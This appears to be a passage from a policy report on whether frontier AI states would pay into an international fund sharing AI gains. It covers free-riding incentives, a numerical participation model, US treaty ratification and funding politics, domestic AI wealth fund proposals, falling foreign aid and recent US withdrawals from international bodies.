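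A frontier AI state's return from sharing would have to come from the markets, allies and common safety rules it may hope to gain. Dennis and colleagues note that allies could help it enforce export controls on AI chips. Safety rules could be very valuable because an accident or attack that starts in one country can do damage in another. Sharing may also make the world more stable. The United States already gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit because collisions between satellites would hurt everyone.

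A country that pays for markets and allies gets most of the benefit itself, much as WTO members get the benefit of low tariffs, but safety and stability benefit everyone. If American money persuades 50 countries to adopt strict rules on dangerous models, China is safer too and has paid nothing. Each frontier AI state would therefore like the other to pay for safety and stability, and donors may free ride as Barrett found polluters do.

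Ho and colleagues, who proposed the Frontier AI Collaborative, say that getting states to take part is one of the main difficulties for an international AI regulator. They suggest, more speculatively, that shared access to AI could attract members, though the United States already has that access.

Dennis and colleagues take seriously the objection that benefit sharing is intractable. It requires many governments and companies to do costly things that often run against their interests, and the long record of missed aid targets suggests that many would not follow through. Recipients know this record, so they are likely to doubt any promise.

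A government that expects the money to stop will offer little in return, whether by opening its markets or by accepting safety rules, which gives the donor less reason to pay. Dennis and colleagues nonetheless recommend starting at once with low-risk forms of sharing, such as basic digital infrastructure. The objection is strongest against large transfers that bring the payer no specific benefit.

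### A worked example

The figures below are illustrative and could be in billions of dollars a year. A frontier AI state gains *G* a year from AI and pays a share *s* of that into a common fund. Membership is worth *B* a year to it, counting markets, allies, safety and stability. The state discounts each future year by a factor of *δ*, so if *δ* is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. If it stops paying, it keeps *B* for one year while its partners work out how to respond, then loses it for good.

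If it stays, it gets *B* − *sG* every year, which is worth (*B* − *sG*)/(1 − *δ*) in total. If it stops paying, it gets *B* once. Staying is at least as good when

*sG* ≤ *δB*.

If *s* is 5%, *G* is 100, *B* is 8 and *δ* is 0.9, the state owes 5 a year (*sG*) and would accept owing up to 7.2 (*δB*), so it stays.

| Case | Owed each year | Most it will pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 5 | 7.2 | Stays |
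| AI gains double to 200 | 10 | 7.2 | Leaves |
| Short political horizon (*δ* = 0.5) | 5 | 4 | Leaves |
| AI gains and the value of membership both double | 10 | 14.4 | Stays |

A government that cares little about later years still gains from membership, which is worth 8 and costs 5, but it prefers one year of benefits without paying to many years as a paying member. A patient government may make the same choice if the bill is a little higher. With *δ* at 0.9 and a bill of 7.5, the state gains 0.5 a year as a member, which is reason enough to join, but once it has joined it would do better to stop paying.

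For AI, the most worrying case is the one where the gains double. As a state's gains grow, it has more reason to stop paying a fixed share of them, unless membership also becomes more valuable. With these figures, the state leaves once its gains pass 144. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled between January and August 2026. A country's gains aren't the same as company revenue, but if they grew at that pace, they would rise from 100 to 144 in under three months. If the rate rose with profits, as in the Windfall Clause, the state would leave sooner.

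Membership might well become more valuable as AI advances, because a bigger AI industry needs more foreign customers and because it matters more that other countries use AI safely when it can do more. But Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI is most strategically important, and a country that is far enough ahead may feel it needs allies less. Barrett found a similar pattern in environmental treaties, where cooperation is often hardest when there is most to gain from it, because only stiff penalties would then deter free riding.

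### The weakest assumptions

The example's least realistic assumption is that a state that stops paying permanently loses everything membership gave it. In practice, customers who had built their systems on American models wouldn't all switch, and countries that had written safety rules into law might keep them. With the starting figures, the state stays only if it would lose at least 70% of *B* by leaving. It would also leave if the benefits lasted five years after the payments stopped, because the most it would pay would fall from 7.2 to 4.7.

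The other members would also have to carry out the punishment, perhaps by refusing cheap American AI, which would hurt them too. Barrett thought large punishments often lack credibility for this reason. Game theorists have proved that players who are patient enough can sustain almost any cooperative arrangement by threatening to retaliate, but the proof assumes that they never renegotiate after somebody cheats. Governments often renegotiate. If the United States left a fund and offered four years later to start paying again, the fund would almost certainly take it back, and everyone would know this in advance.

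Grabisch and colleagues found that putting a price on leaving can produce a larger stable group. Since nobody can collect an exit fee from a sovereign state, the state would probably have to pay it in advance, as a deposit.

The example also assumes that the other members would not change their behaviour. If an American exit would cause China to leave and the fund to collapse, the United States would lose more by leaving. If the fund would continue without it, the United States could stop paying and still enjoy much of the safety and stability.

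Finally, the example assumes that checking costs nothing. A fund that takes a share of AI gains has to find out what those gains are, and companies can hide profits. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the cost of checking in a different kind of agreement, in which two countries promise to hold back AI development. Inspections must be intensive enough to deter cheating but cheap enough for both countries to accept. In its numerical example, a country will pay for inspections that would take about 18 months on average to catch a cheat. Such inspections deter cheating only if a secret project needs at least about seven months to succeed. Meeting both conditions makes cooperation possible in the model but does not guarantee it, so the two countries may still race.

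### Agreeing before anyone has won

A state that already knows it has won the AI race is the hardest to persuade to share the gains. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the United States and China could agree to share before either develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A country may value a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and resources more than a 20% chance of getting all of them, because each additional gain matters less the more it already has.

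The room for a bargain could be large. Suppose, for illustration, that four times the resources are only twice as valuable, and that the United States has an 80% chance of winning all of them and China has a 20% chance. A guaranteed 4% of the resources would be worth as much to China as its gamble, and a guaranteed 64% would be worth as much to the United States as its own. They could bargain over the remaining 32%, and both could still come out ahead after giving some of it to the rest of the world.

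But the argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* depends on a "binding agreement", which sovereign states find hard to make. The paper accepts that the winner would have no incentive to share afterwards. In the worked example, *G* would by then be enormous, and *B* might be close to zero if the winner no longer needed anyone. AI might provide better ways to commit to agreements and verify them, but these would have to be ready before the race ended.

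Some formal evidence suggests that early promises can hold after bad news. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a race in which companies can move faster by being less careful, but a careless winner may cause a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. If the winner has promised to give away part of the prize, losing is less bad, so the companies take fewer risks.

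Their formulas show how even the leader can gain. Suppose the leader has a modest lead (0.2, where full safety would use up a lead of 1), and each company considers a rival's victory 80% as bad as a disaster but a donation to good causes only 20% as bad. Without a promise, the leader is careful enough to have a 25% chance of avoiding disaster. If every company promises to donate half the prize, that chance rises to 45%. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.41, because it still places some value on what it donates. The promise takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company risks being the only one bound.

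Bova and colleagues also found that companies rarely want to back out after learning who is ahead, which counts against the view that an early deal must collapse as soon as a leader emerges. However, the leader in their model still has a dangerous race to run, and the promise to share gains makes that race safer. Once the leader has won, it no longer gets that benefit but still has to pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it.

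*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model. In the model, rivals release AI too early because each fears that the other will take everything. This pressure weakens as the loser's share grows, and disappears with an equal split. But an equal share is ten times the 5% share in the worked example, and here too the winner would have to pay after winning.

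*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more doubtful about promises, arguing that no realistic commitment between states can change their calculations if they believe their survival is at stake. It still concludes that both sides would do better to cooperate than to race, because racing risks war and loss of control over AI. The doubt about promises applies less to a $3 billion fund, since no state's survival depends on it, and the ordinary diplomatic consequences of breaking a promise might be enough to make states keep it. They are less likely to be enough for a promise to share the power that comes with superintelligence, because states may believe their survival depends on keeping that power.

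The uncertainty that makes early agreement attractive may already be fading. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts the American lead over China at about seven months and notes that the incentive to sign may be sensitive to the size of this gap. A seven-month lead is hardly decisive, but it may be enough for American officials to think they will probably win. If they put their chances at 95% instead of 80%, and China agreed, the room for a bargain in the illustration above would shrink from 32% to less than 10%.

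### How rivalry raises the price

A leading AI state also has to consider what its rival might gain. Shared chips or models could reach the rival through a third country, and companies at home cannot use computing power sent abroad. Wiaterek and Snoeij point out that governments tightly control the spread of AI because it has military as well as civilian uses. Dennis and colleagues describe a broader turn towards "AI resource nationalism", with US export controls on chips and chipmaking machines as the main example. If the government in the worked example put these security costs at 3 a year, its total cost would be 8, more than the 7.2 it is willing to bear.

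A state may reject an agreement because of status even when it has no security objection. Keohane (1984) observed in *After Hegemony* that governments may resist a deal that benefits everyone if it benefits others more than them.

Yet rivalry can also make sharing more valuable, because an ally is worth more when a rival is also seeking its support. This favours direct deals, in which the donor chooses the recipient and gets the credit. Money paid into a common fund earns the donor less loyalty, and some of the money may go to the rival's allies. Competition between Washington and Beijing could therefore increase total sharing while leaving a common fund short of money.

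Recipients may have some bargaining power. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote in 2025, could use its position to demand better terms. If several large markets gave favourable access only to contributors, a leading state would gain more by joining and lose more by leaving. But these markets would all need to keep to that policy, even when one of them received a generous offer to abandon it.

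### Whether cooperation needs a dominant state

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger blamed the severity of the Great Depression on the lack of a country able and willing to hold the world economy together by keeping its markets open, lending abroad when times were bad, and supplying cash in a crisis. In 1929, he wrote, "the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't" (quoted in Eichengreen and DeLong's *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*). On this view, an AI agreement without the United States would lack the one member able to carry most of the cost. China has ambitions to lead, but much less AI revenue and computing power. The bad outcomes Kindleberger listed for the future included the United States and Europe competing for leadership.

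Robert Keohane, a political scientist, thought this too gloomy. He argued that international regimes, the rules and shared expectations that guide states in some area, are easier to maintain than to create. A dominant state may help set one up, but the regime can continue after that state declines. In the article *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible* (1984), Keohane expected the United States to become less willing to invest in leadership, but still thought cooperation could persist. The title of Kindleberger's review of Keohane's book, *Hierarchy versus inertial cooperation* (1986), sums up their disagreement well.

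Both were writing mainly about trade and finance, where a country that stops cooperating soon loses something itself. A fund that moves money from a few members to many others gives its contributors less of this incentive to stay. Keohane's argument is also most useful for regimes that already exist. AI sharing bodies that would need large contributions are still proposals, and he accepted that creating a regime takes more favourable conditions than keeping one.

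He did believe that states could create one without a dominant power if their common interests were strong enough. For AI, the obvious candidates are countries that are rich enough to contribute but worry about depending on American or Chinese suppliers. They would get much of the benefit themselves, so the participation constraint is easier to meet for them than for the United States, but they would have much less to share.

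## How national politics limits what governments can promise

A government may be unable to deliver an agreement that it wants and that would leave its country better off. A president, a legislature, companies and voters weigh the costs differently, and several of them can stop the payments. The participation constraint leaves this out because it treats a state as a single decision-maker.

### The two-level game

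In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) described negotiation as a game that each leader plays at two tables. Foreign governments sit at one, and party leaders, ministries and interest groups from the leader's own country sit at the other. Once the negotiators reach a tentative agreement, each side's constituents accept or reject it, and they can't amend it without reopening the talks.

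Putnam used the term "win-set" for all the agreements that could win approval in a country. A deal is possible only where the countries' win-sets overlap. Suppose Congress would approve up to $5 billion a year for an AI fund, and the recipients' parliaments would accept strict safety rules in return for at least $3 billion a year. Any sum from $3 billion to $5 billion could pass on both sides. If a recession lowers Congress's limit to $2 billion, no deal can pass, even if the president is willing to pay more.

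A small win-set can also help a negotiator. If the recipients know that Congress won't go above $3.5 billion, they have little reason to hold out for $5 billion. During the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s, the US Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to find the treaty acceptable. But if the limit is too tight, there may be no deal the other side can accept.

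Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise because it gains by doing so, from involuntary defection, in which a leader means to keep the promise but can't get it approved. Other countries may find it hard to tell which has happened, since a leader who has changed their mind can blame the legislature. In the mid-1980s, German officials feared that President Reagan could not deliver a cut in the US budget deficit even if he sincerely promised one. Threatening the president does little to prevent involuntary defection unless the legislators who vote on the money would also suffer.

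### Where an agreement could stop in the United States

In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 senators can always block it. The 17 least populous states elect 34 senators but have less than a tenth of the country's people. The Senate can also block a treaty by not voting on it, as it has with the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, although presidents of both parties have supported it.

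Senate approval of a treaty does not fund it. Under the US constitution, the government can spend only what Congress has appropriated, which Congress normally does one year at a time. The money therefore also needs the approval of the House of Representatives, which has no vote on treaties. If each year's payment to a fund had a 90% chance of surviving the budget process, the chance of ten payments in a row would be about 35%. Annual appropriation is one reason it is hard for the United States to match the 20-year pledges behind Gavi's vaccine bonds, and it is not among the countries that made them.

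Even an appropriation doesn't guarantee payment. In July 2025, at President Trump's request, Congress cancelled about $8 billion of foreign aid it had already approved. Two months later the Supreme Court let the administration withhold about $4 billion more while a legal challenge continued.

US presidents often use executive agreements, which don't need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, but this limits what they can promise. In the last hours of the Paris climate talks in 2015, American officials insisted on changing one "shall" to "should", because a legally binding duty might have required the Senate's consent. President Obama then joined the Paris Agreement on his own authority. Trump left it, Biden rejoined it, and Trump left again. A president can also withdraw from many treaties, so Senate approval doesn't guarantee that the country will stay in, but leaving an agreement provokes less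 opposition if it never had broad support in Congress.

Voluntary funding would spare the Global Fund for AI a Senate vote, but an American payment would still need an appropriation every year.

### The Senate's conditions for a climate treaty

The US Senate can reject an agreement before negotiations are finished. On 25 July 1997, a little over four months before the climate talks in Kyoto, it passed *S. Res. 98* (1997), known as the Byrd–Hagel resolution after its two main sponsors. The resolution stated that the United States should not sign a climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or one that bound rich countries to new emissions limits unless developing countries took on "new specific scheduled commitments" in the same period.

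The resolution was not binding, but it passed 95 to 0, according to the Congressional Record. Its supporters must therefore have included senators who wanted some kind of climate treaty.

The senators objected mainly to the exemption for developing countries. The UN climate convention counted 129 countries as developing, among them China, India, Brazil, Mexico and South Korea, and negotiators had agreed in Berlin in 1995 to exempt them all from new duties. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), Senator Chuck Hagel argued that industries would move to exempt countries, taking jobs with them and leaving global emissions no lower. He cited a draft study for the Department of Energy, which concluded that limits on six heavy industries would mainly shift output, employment and emissions abroad.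 Trade unions, farmers and manufacturers, who rarely agree, had all testified against the draft treaty.

Hagel's argument about China was serious. He expected China to pass the United States as the largest source of greenhouse gases by 2015, and it did around 2006. The developing countries also had a good case, because they had caused much less of the existing problem and most of their people were far poorer than Americans.

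President Clinton tried to satisfy the Senate. In October 1997 he promised to accept no binding obligations unless "key developing nations meaningfully participate", a phrase later quoted in a Wisconsin Legislature resolution. The Senate sent observers to Kyoto with the American delegation, as Robert Byrd (1998) recalled in *Global Climate Change*. The Kyoto Protocol nonetheless set no new limits for developing countries. Clinton's administration signed it in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate for a vote.

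The conservative Heritage Foundation, in *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen*, says Kyoto failed in the United States because it breached the resolution. The resolution probably revealed opposition more than it created it, since fears about jobs and energy prices might have defeated the treaty anyway. Negotiators finished the text even though, in Putnam's terms, the win-sets did not overlap. The Senate would not accept a treaty that exempted China, and developing countries would not accept one that bound them.

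An AI treaty could face the same problem. China still calls itself a developing country at the UN and is also America's main rival in AI. If a treaty required only rich countries to pay, American companies would in effect help fund a system that cost their Chinese competitors nothing, and a senator could raise much the same objection that Hagel did.

A levy in proportion to AI revenue would meet the first Byrd–Hagel condition, which required commitments from developing countries but not equal ones. However, China's leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If the two countries divided a $3 billion bill on that basis, the United States would pay about $2.7 billion and China about $0.3 billion, which senators might well call unfair too.

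The Kyoto vote is better evidence of how the Senate would treat large levies or binding limits on AI companies than of how it would treat a modest fund. Emissions rules would have affected every factory and household, and they would have worked badly if production moved elsewhere. But a $3 billion payment is about 0.04% of federal spending and would still do some good if China paid nothing. The vote also suggests that a Chinese commitment could win votes in the Senate even if the sum were small.

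### Approval in China

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties and important agreements, and the cabinet approves lesser ones. The Communist Party's leaders decide the outcome beforehand, so a treaty they support is unlikely to be defeated. The committee ratified the Paris Agreement on 3 September 2016, the day before China hosted a summit of the G20 group of large economies.

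China's leaders still have people at home to satisfy. Putnam pointed out that ratification need not be democratic, citing Japan in 1930, where the armed forces had a special role in approving a naval treaty. Chinese ministries, state banks and security agencies may object to a plan that costs them money or gives away technology. Chinese internet users have also complained that the country gives generous foreign aid while many people at home are poor.

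China could therefore join an AI agreement faster than the United States, and its payments would not depend on a yearly public vote. But its partners would find it harder to judge how firm the support was, and its leadership could cancel payments without a contest, just as it could approve them. Chinese negotiators also can't plausibly claim that their legislature is stopping them from paying more.

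### American plans to share AI wealth at home

In 2026, politicians with very little in common proposed giving American citizens a share of American AI companies. People in other countries want a share too.

Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, introduced the most ambitious plan, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on 18 June. Companies with more than $200 million a year in AI sales would pay a one-off tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the government half of their stock. The tax would cover chips and data centres as well as models, so it could reach Nvidia. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate their AI business from them. A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares. The president would choose its members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them.

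In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimated that paying out 5% of the fund each year, or $350 billion, would give everyone in America more than $1,000. The fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, and Sanders conceded that many AI firms are not yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. If it does not pass before that Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse, though Sanders could introduce it again.

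OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April, and in June Trump spoke of giving "pieces" of AI companies to the American public. Companies would donate these shares voluntarily. Nolan (2026), in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*, reported industry estimates that they would give between 1% and 5% of their equity. OpenAI was valued at more than $850 billion, so its donation would have been worth roughly $25 to $125 per American, as a one-time gain. Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist, wanted the government to force companies to hand over 50%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested taxing AI companies or capital gains to pay for long-term income support if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers.

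None of these plans has produced a fund. In February 2025, Trump ordered officials to plan a general sovereign wealth fund, but Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says a president cannot create one by executive order (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). DeHaven also objects that a government with shares in AI companies could not regulate them neutrally. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, similarly worries that such a fund may mainly protect the companies from regulation and competition.

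None of the plans gives people abroad a share either. OpenAI's fund was for "every citizen", and Trump spoke only of the American public. Sanders's bill includes a finding that AI draws on the knowledge of humanity and that its wealth "must benefit humanity", but the money would go on payments "to the American people" and on living standards in the United States. Americans would get $1,000 each whether or not they had ever written anything, and the bill would pay nothing to a novelist in Lagos whose books helped train a model.

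If the fund paid out as Sanders hopes, sending 1% of each year's payments abroad would provide $3.5 billion, more than the target for the Global Fund for AI, and would cost each American about $10 a year. A national fund could make international sharing easier, because a system for collecting the money would already exist. It could also make sharing harder, because any foreign share would come out of payments people had come to expect, and a government that owned half of a company would lose 50 cents of every dollar the company gave away abroad.

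### What the poll on AI stock measured

A national fund appears to be popular. In July 2026 several news outlets reported that nearly 70% of Americans wanted AI companies to hand over half their stock. The figure comes from Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which polled 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June. Verasight told them that a senator had proposed making AI companies hand half their shares to a publicly owned fund, and asked whether they supported the proposal.

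Half of the respondents saw Sanders's name and half saw only "a Senator". Support was 64% among the 841 people who saw the name and 69% among the 849 who didn't. The margin of error is 2.8 percentage points for the full sample, which implies about four points for each half, so chance could explain the gap. According to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 82% of Democrats and 77% of independents were in favour without the name, while Republican support was 59% without it and 48% with it.

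These results are less solid than the headlines suggest. Sanders published his bill the day the survey began, so few people could have heard the case against it. The question offered no "don't know" option and didn't mention any cost to existing shareholders, who include many pension funds. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* lists survey wording, property rights and the risk of discouraging investment among the reasons for caution. Support would probably fall in a real campaign, but it would have to fall a long way to become a minority view.

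The same survey helps explain the idea's appeal. About 72% of respondents agreed that AI would lead to fewer job opportunities, and 47% were very concerned about job losses. Verasight didn't ask whether any of the stock should benefit people in other countries.

South Korea's government faces similar demands. After a labour dispute at the chipmaker Samsung Electronics, Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon said in May 2026 that the benefits of AI "must also go to the public" (Tilo, 2026, *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*). Countries like South Korea are among the most likely contributors to an AI fund without the United States, and their voters will also demand a share of the gains.

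### Foreign aid and the 0.7% target

Public opinion on foreign aid gives some idea of how much money voters will let a government send abroad. In the United States, that opinion rests partly on overestimating how much the country spends. When the health research group KFF polled Americans in early 2025, their average guess was that aid took up about a quarter of the federal budget, while the true share is about 1%. Nearly six in ten thought the country spent too much on aid, but only about a third still thought so after learning the true share.

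This is encouraging for an AI fund, since its cost would be a tiny part of the budget. But people who no longer think aid is too high don't necessarily want more of it, and few voters choose a candidate because of aid. A politician who cuts it seldom loses votes, and can spend the money on something voters notice.

Governments have a poor record of keeping promises about aid. In 1970 the UN General Assembly called on rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in aid. Most donors accepted the target, though the United States never did, and few have met it. Britain put the target into law in 2015, but cut aid to 0.5% in 2021, citing the cost of the pandemic, and in 2025 announced a further cut to 0.3% to pay for defence. A later parliament can undo an earlier one's commitment, and the British law also allowed a government to miss the target if it explained why.

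Aid has since fallen much further. The OECD (2026) reported that its main donors gave $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26% of their combined income, down from 0.34% the year before. After adjusting for inflation and exchange rates, aid fell 23.1%, the largest drop on record. Reaching 0.7% of income would have taken about $470 billion, so the shortfall was nearly 100 times the Global Fund's target.

The United States accounted for three-quarters of the decline in aid in 2025. Its aid fell by 56.9%, and its contributions to the UN system by 87.2%, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). Germany, France, Britain and Japan also made cuts, the first time the five largest donors had all done so in the same year. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden gave more than 0.7% of their gross national income.

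The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) projects that aid will fall by a further 6.9% in 2026 and reach 0.21% of national income by 2028. It attributes the cuts to pressures including strained budgets, defence spending and domestic priorities, and forecasts that these will persist. Direct aid to the least developed countries, the main candidates for help from the Global Fund, is set to fall by 10.9% in 2026 after falling by a quarter in 2025. A new AI fund would have to compete with clinics and food programmes that are already losing funding.

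### Whether citizens come first

Governments can be unwilling to send money abroad for reasons that aren't selfish. An American who loses a job to AI is directly harmed by the technology, and elected governments answer to that person, not to people in other countries. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) describes growing interest in a public fund as a response to this risk. If 10% of the American workforce lost their jobs and each received $30,000 a year, the cost would be about $510 billion a year, well above the annual payout that Sanders expects from his fund.

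Putting citizens first also has a philosophical defense. Thomas Nagel argued in 2005 that full duties of economic justice hold only between people under the same state, because the state imposes its laws on them and acts in their name. He thought a state owes outsiders much less, mainly relief from severe need and respect for their basic rights. On this view, American citizens may claim a share of American AI profits as a matter of justice, while a poor country can ask for humanitarian help.

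Voters who feel abandoned may elect a government that ends every foreign payment, so helping them first might be the only way to preserve an international agreement.

These are strong arguments that a government's own citizens have the first claim, but they don't show that citizens have the only claim. The $3 billion sought for the Global Fund is less than 1% of the $510 billion in the example above. A government could meet nearly all of its duties to displaced workers and still pay, unless its duty to citizens has no upper limit. An unlimited duty seems hard to defend when a dollar buys so much more in a very poor country.

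People abroad also have claims to a share of AI's gains that don't depend on charity. In 2023 *Time* magazine reported that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and abusive text for an OpenAI contractor took home less than $2 an hour. Writers, programmers and artists worldwide produced material that companies used to train their models, usually without paying them. Users abroad supply revenue and feedback. Suppliers such as TSMC and ASML have weaker claims because they can charge high prices, whereas underpaid data workers can't and unpaid authors had no chance to negotiate.

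Job losses abroad may be the hardest case for the citizens-first view. If an American company's AI system replaces call-centre workers in both Ohio and Manila, both groups suffer the same kind of loss. The American government can tax the company's profits to support the workers in Ohio. The Philippine government may lose income tax from the workers in Manila and be able to tax little of the company's profit. Nagel could reply that this is unfortunate but not unjust, though that reply is less convincing when the company earns part of its profit in the Philippines.

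### When sharing serves the donor

Moral claims like these rarely decide aid budgets. Aid tends to last when the donor also benefits. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rose by 59% on average while it held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, and fell back afterwards. The aid rose because the country's vote had become more useful to the United States, since its poverty hadn't changed.

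European aid followed the same pattern in 2025. EU institutions increased their support for Ukraine by 65.2%, to $34.6 billion, much of it in loans. Including this money, OECD donors provided $44.9 billion to Ukraine, compared with $28.1 billion to all the least developed countries together. European governments regard Ukraine's defence as part of their own, so they protected this spending while many cut aid to poorer countries.

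A donor's interest does not reliably ensure that aid continues, however, because governments disagree about what that interest is. The United States cut its own aid to Ukraine by 91.1% in the same year. Food aid has long helped American farmers and shipping companies, yet the OECD expects food aid from all donors to fall by 44.5% between 2024 and 2026.

An international deal can succeed without widespread support at home. Putnam's main example is a 1978 summit in Bonn, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, Japan to pursue faster growth, and President Carter to lift controls on domestic oil prices. In each country, a powerful minority already wanted the policy but was losing the argument until foreign pressure helped it win. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt acted reluctant in public, though his closest advisers suspected that he welcomed the pressure. Carter did not act on oil until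 1979.

The most likely American supporters of a deal to share the gains from AI are companies that sell chips and cloud services, and officials who want other countries to choose American systems over Chinese ones. They might lobby Congress for a scheme that gave poorer countries credit to buy American computing, but they would have little reason to lobby for cash that a recipient could spend on a Chinese model. Lobbying for cash would be left mainly to aid charities and diplomats, who could not prevent the 2025 cuts to the American aid budget.

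## What a withdrawal does to an international body

Since January 2025 the United States has formally left some international bodies and stopped funding others while remaining a member. None of the bodies it has left exists mainly to share AI, but several help poorer countries adopt new technology, so what happened to them is a fair guide to what could happen to an AI fund.

### The legal route out

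A state leaving an organisation still owes its dues during the notice period, which is usually six months to a year and leaves time to bargain. In 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates mail between countries, because he thought its rates favoured China. He won lower costs and cancelled the exit before the notice period ended, according to *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026).

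If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention allows a state to leave only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and requires at least 12 months' notice. Practice has been looser. The UN Charter has no exit clause, but Indonesia withdrew in 1965 and came back the next year, and the UN treated its absence as a pause. The World Health Organization (WHO) also has no exit clause, and when the Soviet Union and its allies left around 1950, it listed them as inactive members until they returned.

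When the United States joined the WHO in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided the country paid what it owed for the current year. Trump gave notice in January 2025, and the exit took effect a year later with about $260 million of dues unpaid. The WHO had no way to collect them. Leaving UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, takes longer because notice takes effect only at the end of the following year. Trump announced the US withdrawal from UNESCO in July 2025, so the United States formally remains a member until 31 December 2026.

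Whether a US president may leave a treaty without Congress's approval has long been disputed. The Constitution requires the Senate's consent to make a treaty but doesn't mention ending one. When President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan on his own authority, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued him. In 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right. Later presidents have also left treaties without Congress's approval, as George W. Bush did with a missile defence treaty in 2002. In 2023 Congress passed a law forbidding any president to leave NATO without an act of Congress or the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Congress could protect an AI treaty in the same way, but no court has ruled on such a law, and a president could still withhold US funding without leaving the treaty.

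Rejoining an international agreement can be harder than leaving it. Trump's second exit from the Paris Agreement took effect in January 2026. A later president could rejoin by sending a letter and waiting 30 days, as Biden did in 2021, but only if the United States belongs to the UN's framework convention on climate change. Trump ordered an exit from that convention too in January 2026. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, and legal scholars disagree about whether that vote would still allow a president to rejoin it or whether 67 senators would have to approve it again.

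### Sixty-six bodies in one memorandum

On 4 February 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14199, which ended US participation in the UN Human Rights Council, barred funding for the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, and told the Secretary of State to review every intergovernmental organisation the country belonged to. On 7 January 2026 he acted on the review. His memorandum, printed in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), directed the government to leave 66 bodies, 31 of them within the UN.

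The list includes many of the UN offices that advise poorer countries on technology, but it leaves out some of the most important ones.

| Body | Work that matters for spreading AI | On the list |
|---|---|---|
| UN Conference on Trade and Development | Advice to developing countries on trade and technology policy | Yes |
| UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs | Help with digital public services; support for UN talks on internet policy | Yes |
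| UN regional commissions for Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia and the Pacific, and Western Asia | Regional planning, including digital and AI policy | Yes |
| UN Institute for Training and Research; UN University | Training for officials; research, some of it on AI | Yes |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Technical standards, radio frequencies and internet access | No |
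| UN Development Programme (UNDP) | Projects with governments in poorer countries, many of them digital | No |
| World Bank | Loans and grants for power, internet connections and public services | No |

For the UN bodies, Trump defined withdrawal as ending participation or funding "to the extent permitted by law". The qualification matters because the United States has no membership to give up in several of them. The Department of Economic and Social Affairs is part of the UN's own staff and gets much of its money from the regular budget, to which the United States owes dues as a UN member. The regional commissions for Africa and Western Asia consist of countries in those regions. In these cases, the United States can only boycott meetings, stop voluntary contributions and hold back part of its dues.

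Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, political scientists who study withdrawals from international organisations, estimate that the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations and that only a handful of these are on the withdrawal list. Those they name include bodies for tropical timber, lead and zinc, and the preservation of cultural property. They point out that Trump kept the country in the organisations where it has the most power, such as the World Bank, where it holds the largest share of votes.

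Self-interest probably explains the ITU's absence from the list too. American satellite companies need the radio frequencies that governments coordinate through it, and an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, has led it since 2023. Kenny and Collinson give a smaller example in *From Great Lakes Parasites to Martian Microbes*. The United States stopped paying many bodies but kept paying a commission that controls sea lampreys, parasites that kill fish in the lakes the country shares with Canada.

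The UNDP is less safe than its absence from the list might suggest, because it depends on voluntary contributions. Trump has proposed ending all voluntary funding to many UN bodies, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026). The review is also still open. In late September 2026 the administration also left a European anti-corruption body, ABC News reported in *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026).

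### The administration's reasons and its critics' replies

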